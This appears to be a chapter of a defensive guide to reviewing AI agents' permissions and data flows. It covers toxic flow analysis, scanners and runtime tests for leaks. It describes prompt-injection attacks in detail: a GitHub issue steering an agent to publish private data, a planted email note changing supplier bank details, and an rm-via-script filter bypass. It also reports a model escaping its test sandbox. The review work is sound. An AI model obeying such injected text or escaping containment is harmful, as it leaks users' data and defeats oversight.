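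Little independent evidence supports toxic flow analysis. Snyk, which sells security software, acquired Invariant Labs in June 2025. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) promotes a preview of the method in the companies' own scanner, MCP-scan. Neither company's announcement gives figures for missed flows or false alarms. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), called the method promising but "still in its early stages".

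### The GitHub MCP case

The main example of a toxic flow is an attack that Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated in May 2025. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers, acting as an outsider, posted an issue in the public repository. It contained instructions to add information about the repository's author.
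2. The account's user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the instructions and opened the private repositories.
4. It put private information into a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone could read it there.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. The demonstration used an account made for the purpose, so it exposed no real victim's data.

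Reading public issues, reading private repositories and opening pull requests are all normal uses of GitHub. The user's credential allowed all three, so one server supplied the whole trifecta, even though no tool was malicious and Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow".

Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. A credential for only the public repository would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have read the private ones. For agents that need several repositories at different times, the company proposes a rule that allows only one per session. Its software enforces the rule by blocking any call that names a different repository from earlier calls.

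The one-repository rule would also have stopped the attack, but it would block legitimate work that involves two repositories. It also wouldn't prevent data from leaking in other ways. If the agent had an email tool, for example, an instruction in an incoming message could make it read one private repository and email the contents to the attacker. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces the rule, and the report on the attack advertises it.

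### From a possible sequence to a working attack

A path on a graph shows what an agent could do, but the attack works only if the model makes each call. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied both the paths and the calls in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers and used a language model to label those that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. People then checked the labels, spending an average of 21 seconds per tool.

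The descriptions suggested that 5,666 tools had at least one of these abilities, and the researchers confirmed 1,062 of them by running the tools. Labels based on descriptions alone may therefore raise many false alarms. However, about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers struggled to get, and others failed to run, so some of the unconfirmed tools could still be dangerous.

A reviewer who checked each of the 1,360 servers separately would have found all three abilities in only two of them. Zhao and colleagues then built ten three-tool sequences, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They tried each sequence ten times in the code editor Cursor, set to run tools automatically. Nine of the ten sequences leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

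Success rates varied widely between sequences. One that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email worked eight times out of ten, while one that combined web pages, work plans and a music catalogue never worked. The researchers think models are easier to lead through tools that fit together naturally. If so, real agents may be more exposed than random combinations suggest, because developers usually choose tools that work well together.

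The attack success rate also depended heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested one sequence with several models, five clients and three styles of malicious prompt. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. These are 2025 models, so the figures don't show how often a current one would fail. Because success rates can vary this much for the same graph, the reviewer can measure them only by testing the agent.

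### Eight combinations in the support agent

A small version of the shop's support agent shows how to use the analysis to compare fixes. Suppose the developer has already made the database account read-only and limited `read_ticket` to the open ticket. The agent still has:

- two untrusted sources: the ticket's text and the customer-notes field;
- two private tables: customers and orders;
- two outlets: `send_email` and `fetch_url`.

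An attack needs one input, one type of data and one action. With two of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In one of them, a ticket tells the agent to look up another customer's phone number and request a web page with the number in its address. The attacker owns the site and reads the number from the site's log.

Removing `fetch_url` leaves one outlet, so 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations remain. The tool can also bring in web pages, a third untrusted source. Counting web pages would make the starting total 12, but removing the tool would still leave four.

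The developer might next restrict `send_email` so that it can write only to the ticket's author. Anyone can open a ticket, so an attacker could still open one, ask for another customer's details and receive them in the reply.

Row-level security stops that leak by limiting every query to the author's records, provided the software around the model, not the model, supplies the customer number. The agent may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the database returns only records the attacker could already see.

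| Controls in place | Combinations left | What an attacker who opens a ticket can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 8 | Any customer's details and orders |
| No `fetch_url` | 4 | Any customer's details and orders |
| No `fetch_url`, and email only to the ticket's author | 4 | Any customer's details and orders |
| Both of those, and queries limited to the author's records | 4 | The attacker's own details and orders |

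Limiting the queries is the biggest improvement, but it doesn't change the number of toxic flows. The agent still has two sources, two tables and an outlet, but the attacker can no longer get anyone else's data from the tables. A reviewer who reported only that number would credit the developer for removing `fetch_url` but not for limiting the queries.

The email restriction is still worth keeping. A fraudster might persuade an honest customer to paste a "refund code" into a ticket when the code contains hidden instructions to send the customer's address elsewhere. With the restriction, the data can go only to the customer. Both controls depend on knowing who opened the ticket. If an attacker can open a ticket in another customer's name and give a different reply address, the agent will look up the victim's records and send them to the attacker.

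A strict reading of the Rule of Two would still require a person to approve every reply, because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and communicates externally. The reviewer could reasonably decide that a customer's own order history is not private from that customer and record that decision along with the controls it depends on.

### Combinations across several agents

Developers sometimes divide tools among several agents so that no single agent has a dangerous combination. This doesn't help if one agent can pass an attacker's influence to another, as a support agent might when it hands a task to a billing agent.

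Parisel offers a formal way to look for such links. In this model, two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, such as a shared queue. Influence runs from the writer to the reader. Agents also meet if they can exchange messages directly, which the model treats as influence in both directions because a reply can carry injected text back to the agent that made the request.

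The model doesn't treat every meeting as important. It arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below. The distance between actions on two different resources is:

`d = F × 2^-(2D + 1)`

`D` is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth zero. `F` is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Actions in different divisions are therefore far apart, and for a given `F`, each extra level the resources share divides the distance by four. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

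When two agents share a resource, the model calculates the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches the company's chosen threshold, the model adds an arrow from the first agent to the second in the influence graph. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

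In Parisel's worked example, a finance agent can write wire transfers and put approvals in a signing queue. An engineering agent can read that queue and the manifest for a software release. Finance and engineering both belong to the operations division, at depth 1, and `F` is 1.75. The distance between the transfers and the manifest is 1.75 × 2⁻³ = 0.21875. This equals the threshold, so the model adds an arrow.

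Each agent is within the example's limit of 0.5 on a single agent's reach. The model still reports the pair, because an approval in the queue gives access to the manifest. Parisel calls this collusion, although it requires no intent. The model also reports the opposite arrangement, in which an agent that seeks access can influence the agent that decides whether to grant it. In the example, the first agent writes the evidence that the second reads before deciding.

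The results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it slightly, to 0.22, would remove both findings from the example. Parisel leaves the choice of threshold to the company and recommends recording the reasons for it.

Distance can also be a poor guide to harm. Suppose everything the shop's support and billing agents can use belongs to one department at depth 2. With the same `F`, the greatest possible distance would be 1.75 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.055, well below the example's threshold. The model would add no arrow, even if a customer's ticket could lead to a false refund. It also has no label for text from outsiders, so a reviewer would have to add one separately.

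Parisel provides a formal model and an illustrative example but no field test. There is no evidence yet of how many real problems the model would find or how many harmless links it would report.

A simpler and more cautious check is to treat the whole team as one agent with everyone's permissions. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) supports this approach with a model of five agents. No single agent could violate a particular safety requirement, but 10 of the 31 possible groups could. Dividing the permissions among a group's members did not reduce what the group could do. This check will raise false alarms if the agents cannot influence each other.

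*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applied the Rule of Two to a team of agents by tracing the routes that text can take. The check flags any agent that can change state or send something out, if both untrusted text and private data can reach it. It was tried on a test team of five agents that paid a company's suppliers. One agent read email, and the others checked invoices, approved payments, made payments and coordinated the work. Each agent followed the rule when checked alone, but the check of the whole team flagged all of them except the email agent. In some cases the route was a shared ledger, where the invoice agent wrote notes that the approval and payment agents could read.

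Alhindi then tested the prediction with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account seven times. No money went to the attacker during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

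Alhindi fixed the team by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The fix works because the team needs only those few fields from each email. The support agent has to read what customers write, so its developer would need to restrict its data or actions, or cut its link to the billing agent.

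The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and the test involved one team and one malicious email, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems. The graph was unusually reliable because Alhindi built the system on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that blocks any connection not in its specification. In most companies, agents' permissions are spread across tokens, files, network rules and code, and a reviewer who misses one of these may leave a route off the graph. The method also assumes that the team's members and links don't change after release. If agents can create other agents while they run, the reviewer would have to repeat the analysis as the team changes.

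## Scanning code and configuration

A graph of an agent's tools can leave out connections that exist only in code the review team hasn't read. A static analysis scanner, which examines code and configuration without running the agent, can process thousands of files in minutes and flag the lines a person should check.

Scanning also helps a reviewer check whether a tool is as narrow as its description. Suppose the online shop replaces its support agent's general `query_database` tool with `find_order`, which should return a single order. If a flaw in `find_order` lets the caller run any query, the agent still has the excess functionality the developer wanted to remove. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. In 43 of them (81%), untrusted input could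 reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command, a file path or a database query.

### What a scanner reads

*Agents as Software* (2026) lists material that exists before an agent runs: prompts, tool definitions, policies, memory and retrieval settings, and workflow structure. Scanners may also read the tools' source code, files that could contain passwords or keys, and the configuration files that determine which MCP servers start and what access they have.

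The simplest scanners search code and configuration for risky patterns, such as a call to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. A pattern search is fast, but it doesn't show whether the text comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. Taint analysis is designed to show this by tracing data from sources, where it enters the program, to sinks, where it could do harm.

### Tracing data through a tool

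Here is a flawed version of `find_order`:

```python
@tool
def find_order(order_number):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + order_number + "'"
    return database.execute(query)
```

The code pastes the order number straight into the database command. If the argument is `' OR '1'='1`, the database treats part of it as a command and returns every order. A taint analysis finds the flaw in four steps:

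1. It marks `order_number` as a source, because the model supplies it and may have copied it from a customer's ticket.
2. It builds a data-flow graph. The order number goes into `query`, and `query` goes into `database.execute`.
3. It looks for validation along the way, such as a parameterised query or a check that the number contains only digits. This code has neither.
4. It checks which sinks the source can reach. `database.execute` is a sink, so the scanner reports the path.

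Real tools are longer, so the analysis needs rules for how the mark spreads. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the main ones. A variable becomes tainted when it receives a tainted value, and so does an object that contains one. Taint also passes from an argument to the function that receives it, and from a function's result to whatever the caller stores it in.

The scanner MCP-BiFlow traces data in two directions. It follows the model's arguments forward to dangerous operations, and it traces what a tool returns backward to see whether it includes outside content. For a tool that fetches web pages, the second check shows that a stranger's text can reach the model. The reviewer can check the list of untrusted inputs against these results.

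Validation is hard to judge automatically because a check may be present but useless. Hou and colleagues found a text-editing server that accepted only absolute file paths, which start from the top of the disk, and then put the path into a system command. An absolute path can still contain characters that start another command, so the check did not prevent an attack.

### What ordinary scanners miss

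General-purpose scanners work well when they can identify where outside input enters a program. Web applications usually declare those places in a standard way, but MCP servers vary. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python servers and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers. Of the Python servers, 54 declared each tool directly above its function. Of the JavaScript and TypeScript servers, 44 used a general handler that receives every call and picks the tool by name. A scanner that doesn't recognise this handler won't mark the call's arguments as outside input, so it won't trace where they go.

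The researchers tested five scanners on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities. CodeQL, which can trace data across functions, found one with its default queries. Semgrep, which matches code patterns in many languages, found eight. Snyk Code found 10, MCPScan 11 and MCP-BiFlow 30. The comparison favours MCP-BiFlow because its developers chose the cases, and the test included no safe code, so it could not measure false alarms. The low scores are still a reason not to rely on a company's existing scanner to check agents.

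Handoffs between agents cause a similar problem. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The developer lists the operations agent as a possible handoff for the research agent, and the agent framework (the library that runs the agents) creates the connection from that one line. An ordinary analysis finds no connection because no function in the research agent calls the email tool.

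Two tools can also affect each other without any link in the code. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can have the agent write `rm` into a script and then run the script, because the command tool checks only the command it receives, not the contents of the file. Neither tool calls the other, so the attack path depends on which tool calls the model makes at runtime.

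Some excess permissions appear only in configuration. This invented MCP entry starts a file server:

```json
"files": {
  "command": "file-server",
  "args": ["/"]
}
```

On Linux or macOS, the single slash gives the server access to the whole disk, within the permissions of the account that runs it. A scanner without rules for MCP processes the slash as ordinary text in a data file.

### Agent Audit

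Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, present a scanner that combines four kinds of check:

- The code check runs a taint analysis on Python and looks for prompts that mix user input into the developer's instructions.
- The credential check searches for keys, tokens and database logins, and tries to rule out placeholders.
- The configuration check reads nine MCP formats and looks for problems such as broad file access, missing authentication and unverified servers.
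- The privilege check looks for programs that can gain administrator rights, read the system's password store or run commands without isolation.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. Findings inside a tool function start at 0.90, and those in ordinary functions at 0.55. If Agent Audit detects validation, it multiplies the score by 0.20. With no other adjustment, a finding in a tool function falls to 0.18, and Agent Audit suppresses anything below 0.30. This removes many false alarms, but it can also hide real flaws. For example, Agent Audit counts `isinstance()` as validation, but `isinstance()` checks only an argument's type. The harmful order number above is ordinary text, so it would pass a check that the argument is text.

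Zhang and colleagues compared Agent Audit with Semgrep and with Bandit, a security scanner for Python. Their benchmark has 22 samples containing 42 known flaws.

| Scanner | Flaws found, out of 42 | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 95.2% | 6 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26.2% | 0 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 23.8% | 0 |

The paper gives Bandit's share as 29.7% (11 of 37) because it counts only 26 misses. The table calculates each scanner's share out of all 42 flaws.

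Agent Audit's developers also built the benchmark, so it favours the kinds of flaw they had in mind. Semgrep found none of the 10 flaws in MCP configuration and one of the 12 exposed credentials. Much of Agent Audit's lead therefore comes from covering more kinds of file and flaw, not from tracing data better. That coverage is valuable to a reviewer, but the benchmark's 22 samples are too few to predict how the scanner would perform on a new project.

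A more serious limitation is that Agent Audit traces data only within a single function. If `find_order` passed the order number to a helper that built the query, Agent Audit would not follow the number into the helper. Such calls are common. Zha and colleagues mapped the code behind 668 MCP tools, and 427 of them (64%) called at least one other function in the same project. Agent Audit also does only a simple text search on JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages of many MCP servers.

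### AgentFlow's dependency graph

AgentFlow, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, looks at how the parts of a system connect. It recognises 143 constructs from five agent frameworks, including the lines that declare tools, handoffs and shared memory. From these it builds an agent dependency graph with three kinds of link:

- component links show which prompt, model, tools and memory belong to each agent;
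- control links show which tools or agents can run next, and whether an approval step comes first;
- data links show where information can travel.

Nobody can know in advance which tool the model will choose, so the graph includes every transfer the code permits. In the research example, it connects the research agent to the operations agent and then to the email tool.

AgentFlow uses the graph to produce an agent bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, while AgentFlow's version lists agents, prompts, models, tools and memory, and records which of them belong together. Without those links, the list would show that `send_email` exists but not which agents can send email.

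AgentFlow completed 98 of 100 sampled projects and recorded 2,295 components with 1,008 links. A tool from the company Trusera listed more entries (3,615), but none of them were agents or tools, and it recorded no links. These counts don't show that every entry is correct. The bill of materials also doesn't include what each credential permits, so a reviewer who starts a permissions inventory from it still needs to find that information elsewhere.

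The graph can also answer a security question: can text in a prompt influence a powerful tool? AgentFlow reports a prompt, an agent and a tool together if three conditions hold:

1. Information from the prompt can reach the agent.
2. The agent can call the tool.
3. Information from the agent can enter the tool's arguments.

The first condition covers indirect routes, so it would catch a prompt that reaches the operations agent through the research agent. The developer in that example requires approval for every email, but the path still meets all three conditions because the query has no exception for approval steps. A reviewer therefore has to check whether approval is in place and works.

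Wang and colleagues ran this query on 5,399 public Python projects. It flagged 238 of them (4.4%) and produced 4,357 findings, or about 18 per flagged project. The most common risk, sending data externally, affected 129 projects.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the findings by hand and judged 73 to be correct. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a valid path from the prompt to the tool, but the researchers thought AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool's action. Of those 25, 13 involved reading local files, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved calculators that could not run general code.

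Whether a finding counts as a false alarm depends partly on what the reviewer is looking for. The 20 cases that involve reading matter to a reviewer concerned with data access. A read-only tool is enough for a leak if an outsider can influence which file or record the agent reads and the agent can also send email.

The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no findings, and found nine missed risks. AgentFlow missed some because developers had written their own wrappers around commands, and others because the program attached tools while running. The 9% is a share of the unflagged agents, so it doesn't mean that AgentFlow finds 91% of all risks. Suppose a scan correctly flags 300 agents and leaves 2,000 agents with powerful tools unflagged. If 9% of those 2,000 have a real risk, the scan has missed 180 agents and found 300 out of 480, or about 63%.

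### The same operation in different contexts

A powerful operation in the code may be harmless if outsiders can't influence it. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, illustrates this with three tools that run system commands in different ways. Simplified versions might look like this:

```python
# 1. The model chooses the command
run(command)

# 2. A fixed command replaces the model's choice
command = "show-version"
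run(command)

# 3. Only commands on an approved list can run
if command in APPROVED:
    run(command)
```

A search for `run` would flag all three. The first is dangerous if an attacker can influence the model. In the second, the attacker's text never reaches the operation. The safety of the third depends on the approved list, which may offer little protection if it includes a command for deleting files.

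For each sensitive operation, Cui's scanner, AgentSecGraph, collects evidence about where the input comes from, whether the input can reach the operation, what checks might restrict it and what effect the operation could have. A person then decides whether there is a vulnerability.

In 67 agent projects, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that input could reach 9,821 of them (41%), and possible checks on 3,075 (13%). The remaining 59% may still be open to outside influence, because the scanner follows data only over short distances and its analysis is weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python. It found a path from input to 84% of operations that write files but to only 2% of those that control a browser. Cui warns against reading such differences as differences in risk.

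Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 of the projects in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure to the developer, and the other 20 had protections or restrictions that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. These results show that making an agent perform a powerful operation is weak evidence of a flaw until someone has examined the protections around it. The 22 cases were not a random sample, so they don't indicate what share of all sensitive operations is vulnerable.

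AgentSecGraph found no explicit information about privileges in any of the 67 projects. This is a major gap for a review of excessive agency, because permissions are often set outside the code. The flawed `find_order` tool would expose every customer's orders if its database account could read the whole table, but only the current customer's orders if row-level security were in place. The code is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to check the permissions of the account the tool uses alongside the scanner's findings.

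### How many alerts are correct

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, varies greatly with the type of problem. Kraishan checked 42 alerts of each type from a pattern-matching scanner for MCP servers. The scanner was correct in 93% of alerts about software dependencies without a fixed version, 24% of those about overly broad access, and 17% of those about command injection. A missing version number is visible in a single line, but whether access is too broad depends on how the program uses it and what the task needs.

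Some scanners estimate what access a task needs from its description. *CatchBench* (2026) tests rules that compare the verbs in a task with the level of permission granted. If the description uses words the rules don't cover, they treat the task as needing only read access and flag anything more. For example, a task to "sort out" a customer's address could trigger a false alarm.

A few false positives can greatly reduce a scanner's precision when few tools have excessive permissions. Suppose three of 100 tools do. If the scanner flags all three but also wrongly flags nine others, it misjudges only 9% of the tools, but just three of its 12 alerts (25%) are correct.

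Zha and colleagues compared several scanners on the same 100 real MCP servers. They counted an alert as confirmed only if a person could reproduce the reported effect in an isolated test environment.

| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model reading the code by itself | 126 | 64 | 51% |
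| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own scanner | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Semgrep raised no false alarms on Agent Audit's benchmark but 114 unconfirmed alerts here. Some of those may be real flaws that the researchers couldn't reproduce, but the difference suggests a benchmark of known flaws doesn't reliably predict how many false alarms a scanner will raise on ordinary code.

SCAN-MCP uses a language model to propose what each tool reads and changes, and which tools could pass something to each other. Fixed rules then discard proposals that lack evidence or don't form a plausible path. It also looks for attacks that need several tools. The researchers confirmed 19 of its 20 alerts for such attacks, and in all 19, calling only the last tool did not produce the harmful effect.

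The filters that make SCAN-MCP precise also cause it to miss flaws. Without them, it produced 519 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed alerts and 44 confirmed ones. That may be a good trade-off for a survey of thousands of servers, but a reviewer with one agent and ten tools has time to check the longer list.

Using more than one scanner can also catch more flaws. SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard together found 148 confirmed flaws that involved a single tool. SCAN-MCP found 105 and AI-Infra-Guard found 70, with only 27 in common. A reviewer shouldn't require scanners to agree on a flaw, since that would have discarded 121 of the 148.

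Scanners do much worse at detecting malicious skills, which can contain code as well as instructions. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested three existing scanners on skills from sources excluded from its training data. Cisco's scanner detected 2.5% of the malicious skills, and SkillSpector detected none. SkillFortify detected 25.3%, but it also flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones.

According to *SkillsMetric* (2026), static analysis can find unusual code but struggles with normal code that serves a harmful purpose. For example, the same file-upload code in a skill can back up a user's data or steal it. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 listings (38%) they had all checked in a public registry of skills. A clean result from one of these scanners is therefore little reason to trust a skill.

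### Code that scanners cannot read

A scan covers only the files and frameworks the scanner supports. AgentFlow supports five frameworks and Python code, and needs updates when those frameworks change. If a developer has written their own agent loop, AgentFlow may find few agents or none. If the support agent has four tools at runtime and the scanner found only three, the scan has not checked the fourth.

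Large surveys also leave some tools unchecked. SCAN-MCP could not match 9,654 of 90,200 tools (10.7%) to the code that runs them, and it left them out of its analysis. Their safety is therefore unknown, and a reviewer should list such tools separately from those that passed.

Remote servers are even harder to check because their code runs on someone else's computers. Kraishan could obtain source code for only 66.3% of the servers in the official MCP registry. Even where an operator publishes the code, the server may be running a different version. Tool descriptions are a poor substitute for the code. Shi and colleagues found that 65% of 1,856 tool descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% included security restrictions. For a remote tool, the reviewer has to rely on limiting its credential and treating its output as untrusted.

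Programs can also load tools while they run, for example from a database or in response to a user's request, so the tools' names may not appear anywhere in the files. Some scanners therefore connect to the servers and request the current tool list, which can also reveal poisoned descriptions. A later change to a description would require another scan.

Agent Scan, a scanner from Snyk, starts the local MCP servers listed in a configuration file to read their tool descriptions. This runs whatever commands the file contains, including malicious ones. Snyk's documentation recommends scanning untrusted files in an isolated environment, and by default the scanner prompts for consent before starting each server. It also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, which a company with confidential internal tools may not want.

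### From a possible path to an exploitable one

Static analysis has to allow for many things a program might do, so it reports some paths that no attacker could use. Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 server projects and grouped its results into 549 possible flaws. After manual review, they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. All but seven of these allowed an attacker to run code.

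The first round of review rejected 216 of the 549. In 122 of those cases, the user's input did not control where a request went. In 53, the destination was fixed or came only from the configuration, and in 21, the code's own checks prevented the attack. The final review used stricter standards because the researchers planned to report the flaws to developers, so some of the rejected cases may be real flaws.

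Shi and colleagues examined repairs to 41 vulnerabilities in MCP servers and found that four remained exploitable. One server that converts web pages to text had added a check to block private network addresses, but attackers could get around it. After a repair, the reviewer should try the original attack and some variations, because the scanner may accept the new check without testing whether it works.

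Even a confirmed flaw in a tool causes harm only if the model sends the tool a dangerous argument. Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts aimed at known flaws in MCP servers and gave them to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without added defences, 56.6% of the attempts succeeded. When they added specific warnings to the tool descriptions and made the model reconsider each call, the rate fell to 0.04%. The flawed code did not change, so a scan of the servers would have given the same result both times.

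## Testing how the running agent uses its access

The same code and permissions can be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, so the reviewer also has to run the agent. A static scanner can show that the online shop's support agent can email a customer's phone number to a courier, but not whether the agent will do so when someone asks it to report a lost parcel.

Running the agent shows which tool the model picks when several would work, what data it puts into each call, and how it reacts to errors and hostile instructions. Testers can also learn something about remote tools whose code only the supplier can read, by recording what the agent sends to them and what they return.

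### Setting up a safe test

During a test, an agent may do the damage the reviewer is worried about, so the tester starts with simulated tools. These look the same to the model but only log each call and return a prepared answer. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, uses simulated tools and never touches a live network. For every call, it records the tool, the arguments, any defence's decision and the final action.

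The test data should be fake but realistic, with a unique value in every field of every customer record. If one customer's phone number turns up in an email to another, a text search will show which record it came from. Someone also has to read a sample of the messages to look for paraphrased data, which the search would miss.

Simulated tools show what the agent tries to do, but not whether anything would stop it. For example, a simulated database has no row-level security unless the tester builds it in. The tester therefore needs to run the agent again on a private copy of the real services, using dummy credentials that work only there. These credentials should have the same permissions as the ones the agent will use after release, because testing with fewer permissions will make the agent look safer than it is.

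The test environment also has to contain the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that during external testing Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it is a good reason to keep real data and working credentials off the test machine and to block its outgoing connections.

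The tester should restore the data and the agent's memory to their starting state between runs, because a deletion or a saved note from one run can affect the next.

### Data over-exposure without an attacker

An agent can leak data while doing an ordinary task for an honest user. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data over-exposure" for cases where an agent sends a third party information that the user did not intend to share and the task did not need. In one example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the payment date from a transaction log. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, and the agent emails the card number and security code along with the date.

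Neither this example nor any of the AgentRaft tests involved an attacker. A reviewer who tested only for prompt injection would miss the problem, and a filter for malicious instructions would have nothing to detect.

Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

`D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total`

where:

- `D_total` is everything the source tool returned;
- `D_trans` is the data the agent sent to the third party;
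- `D_int` is the data the user explicitly asked to send;
- `D_nec` is data the user didn't mention but the task can't do without.

The formula takes what the agent sent and removes what the user requested and what the task required. The last part keeps only data from the source, so a greeting the model wrote doesn't count.

Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to email a courier the parcel number and delivery address for order 4417. The agent looks up the order and gets seven fields: parcel number, address, customer's name, phone number, items, price and the last four digits of the payment card. It sends the courier the name, phone number and card digits along with the parcel number and address.

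The staff member asked for two of those five fields. The courier also needs the name to deliver the parcel to the right person, so three fields are legitimate. The over-exposed data is what remains:

`D_OE = {phone number, card digits}`

The phone number is debatable because a courier might find it useful, but Lin and colleagues count a field as necessary only if the agent could not complete the request without it. A shop that normally gives couriers phone numbers should say so in the task description, or its reviewer will report this normal practice as a leak.

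### How AgentRaft finds over-exposure

Ordinary test requests seldom lead an agent through every route by which data could leave. AgentRaft first works out those routes, then writes requests to trigger them:

1. It builds a tool-call graph. An arrow runs from one function to another if the first one's output could supply the second one's input. A quick check of data types removes impossible pairs, and a language model removes pairs that make no sense together. Each remaining arrow gets a short instruction, such as reading an email and then sending a message based on its content.
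2. It generates prompts. AgentRaft finds every path without loops from a source to a sink and joins the instructions along it. It then takes a fake record and chooses which fields the user will ask to send. A language model turns all this into a natural request. Since AgentRaft chose the fields in advance, it knows exactly what the user intended to share.
3. It runs the agent and tracks the data. It marks the fields nobody asked to send and records the data at the source, at each tool along the way and at the sink. A language model looks for marked fields that the agent has reworded or combined.
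4. Three models judge the result. For each marked field that reached the sink, they decide whether leaving it out would have prevented the task. The majority decides.

The vote made the judgements much more reliable. On 100 requests to an office agent, half of which caused over-exposure, each model alone wrongly flagged 8 to 22 necessary fields and missed 16 to 22 over-exposed ones. When the models voted, they wrongly flagged 4 and missed 3.

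Mistakes at earlier steps can also hide a leak. AgentRaft found 653 of the 720 arrows in graphs that people had drawn by hand, and added 42 that did not belong. It missed some of the other 67 because a tool's description did not make clear what data the tool used. AgentRaft never tests a path that depends on a missing arrow.

### What the AgentRaft tests found

Lin and colleagues first tested four agents they had built around popular MCP tools, with 233 functions in total. They ran the agents in AgentDojo, a test environment other researchers released in 2024 for studying prompt injection. AgentRaft tried five prompts on each of 474 paths, and 93% of the prompts made the agent follow the intended path. It reported over-exposure on 319 paths, and people confirmed 295 of them, a precision of 92.48%.

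With 150 prompts, AgentRaft covered 75 of the 76 affected paths in the office agent. Randomly generated prompts with the same three judges covered only nine. The 150 prompts took about half an hour to write, run and judge, so a developer could repeat the test after each change.

The 98.68% shows how fast AgentRaft can again find the 76 paths it had already found on the same agent, which people had then confirmed. Nobody knows how many other paths it missed, so the figure doesn't show that AgentRaft finds nearly all over-exposure. Lin and colleagues don't report a share for all affected paths because they had no complete list.

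The researchers then tested five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. Each agent kept its own software and system prompt, but all five used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same tools. Of 2,337 tests in which the agent followed the intended path at least once, 759 (32.48%) showed over-exposure. In the runs that leaked data, about 80% of the fields the agents sent were over-exposed. These over-exposed fields included passwords, similar secrets and customers' personal details.

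A path counted as affected if any of its five prompts caused a leak. The share of single runs that leaked was lower, at 26.31%, so a tester who tries each path once will miss some leaks. The researchers inspected only some of the results by hand. If AgentRaft was as precise here as in the first test, about 57 of the 759 affected paths were false alarms, which would reduce their share to about 30%.

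The table gives the share of runs with over-exposure:

| Agent | All tasks | Social-platform tasks | Data-analysis tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.67% | 27.80% | 1.40% |
| Hermes | 23.43% | 28.28% | 10.17% |
| OpenClaw | 30.62% | 65.12% | 3.74% |
| Gemini CLI | 32.18% | 41.09% | 5.95% |
| Codex | 33.60% | 46.45% | 2.25% |

Because the model was the same, the differences come from the surrounding software, for instance from how much retrieved data it keeps in the context or passes to the next tool. Several of the products normally run on their own company's models, so the table does not rank them as most people use them. A reviewer has to test the combination of model and software that the developer plans to release.

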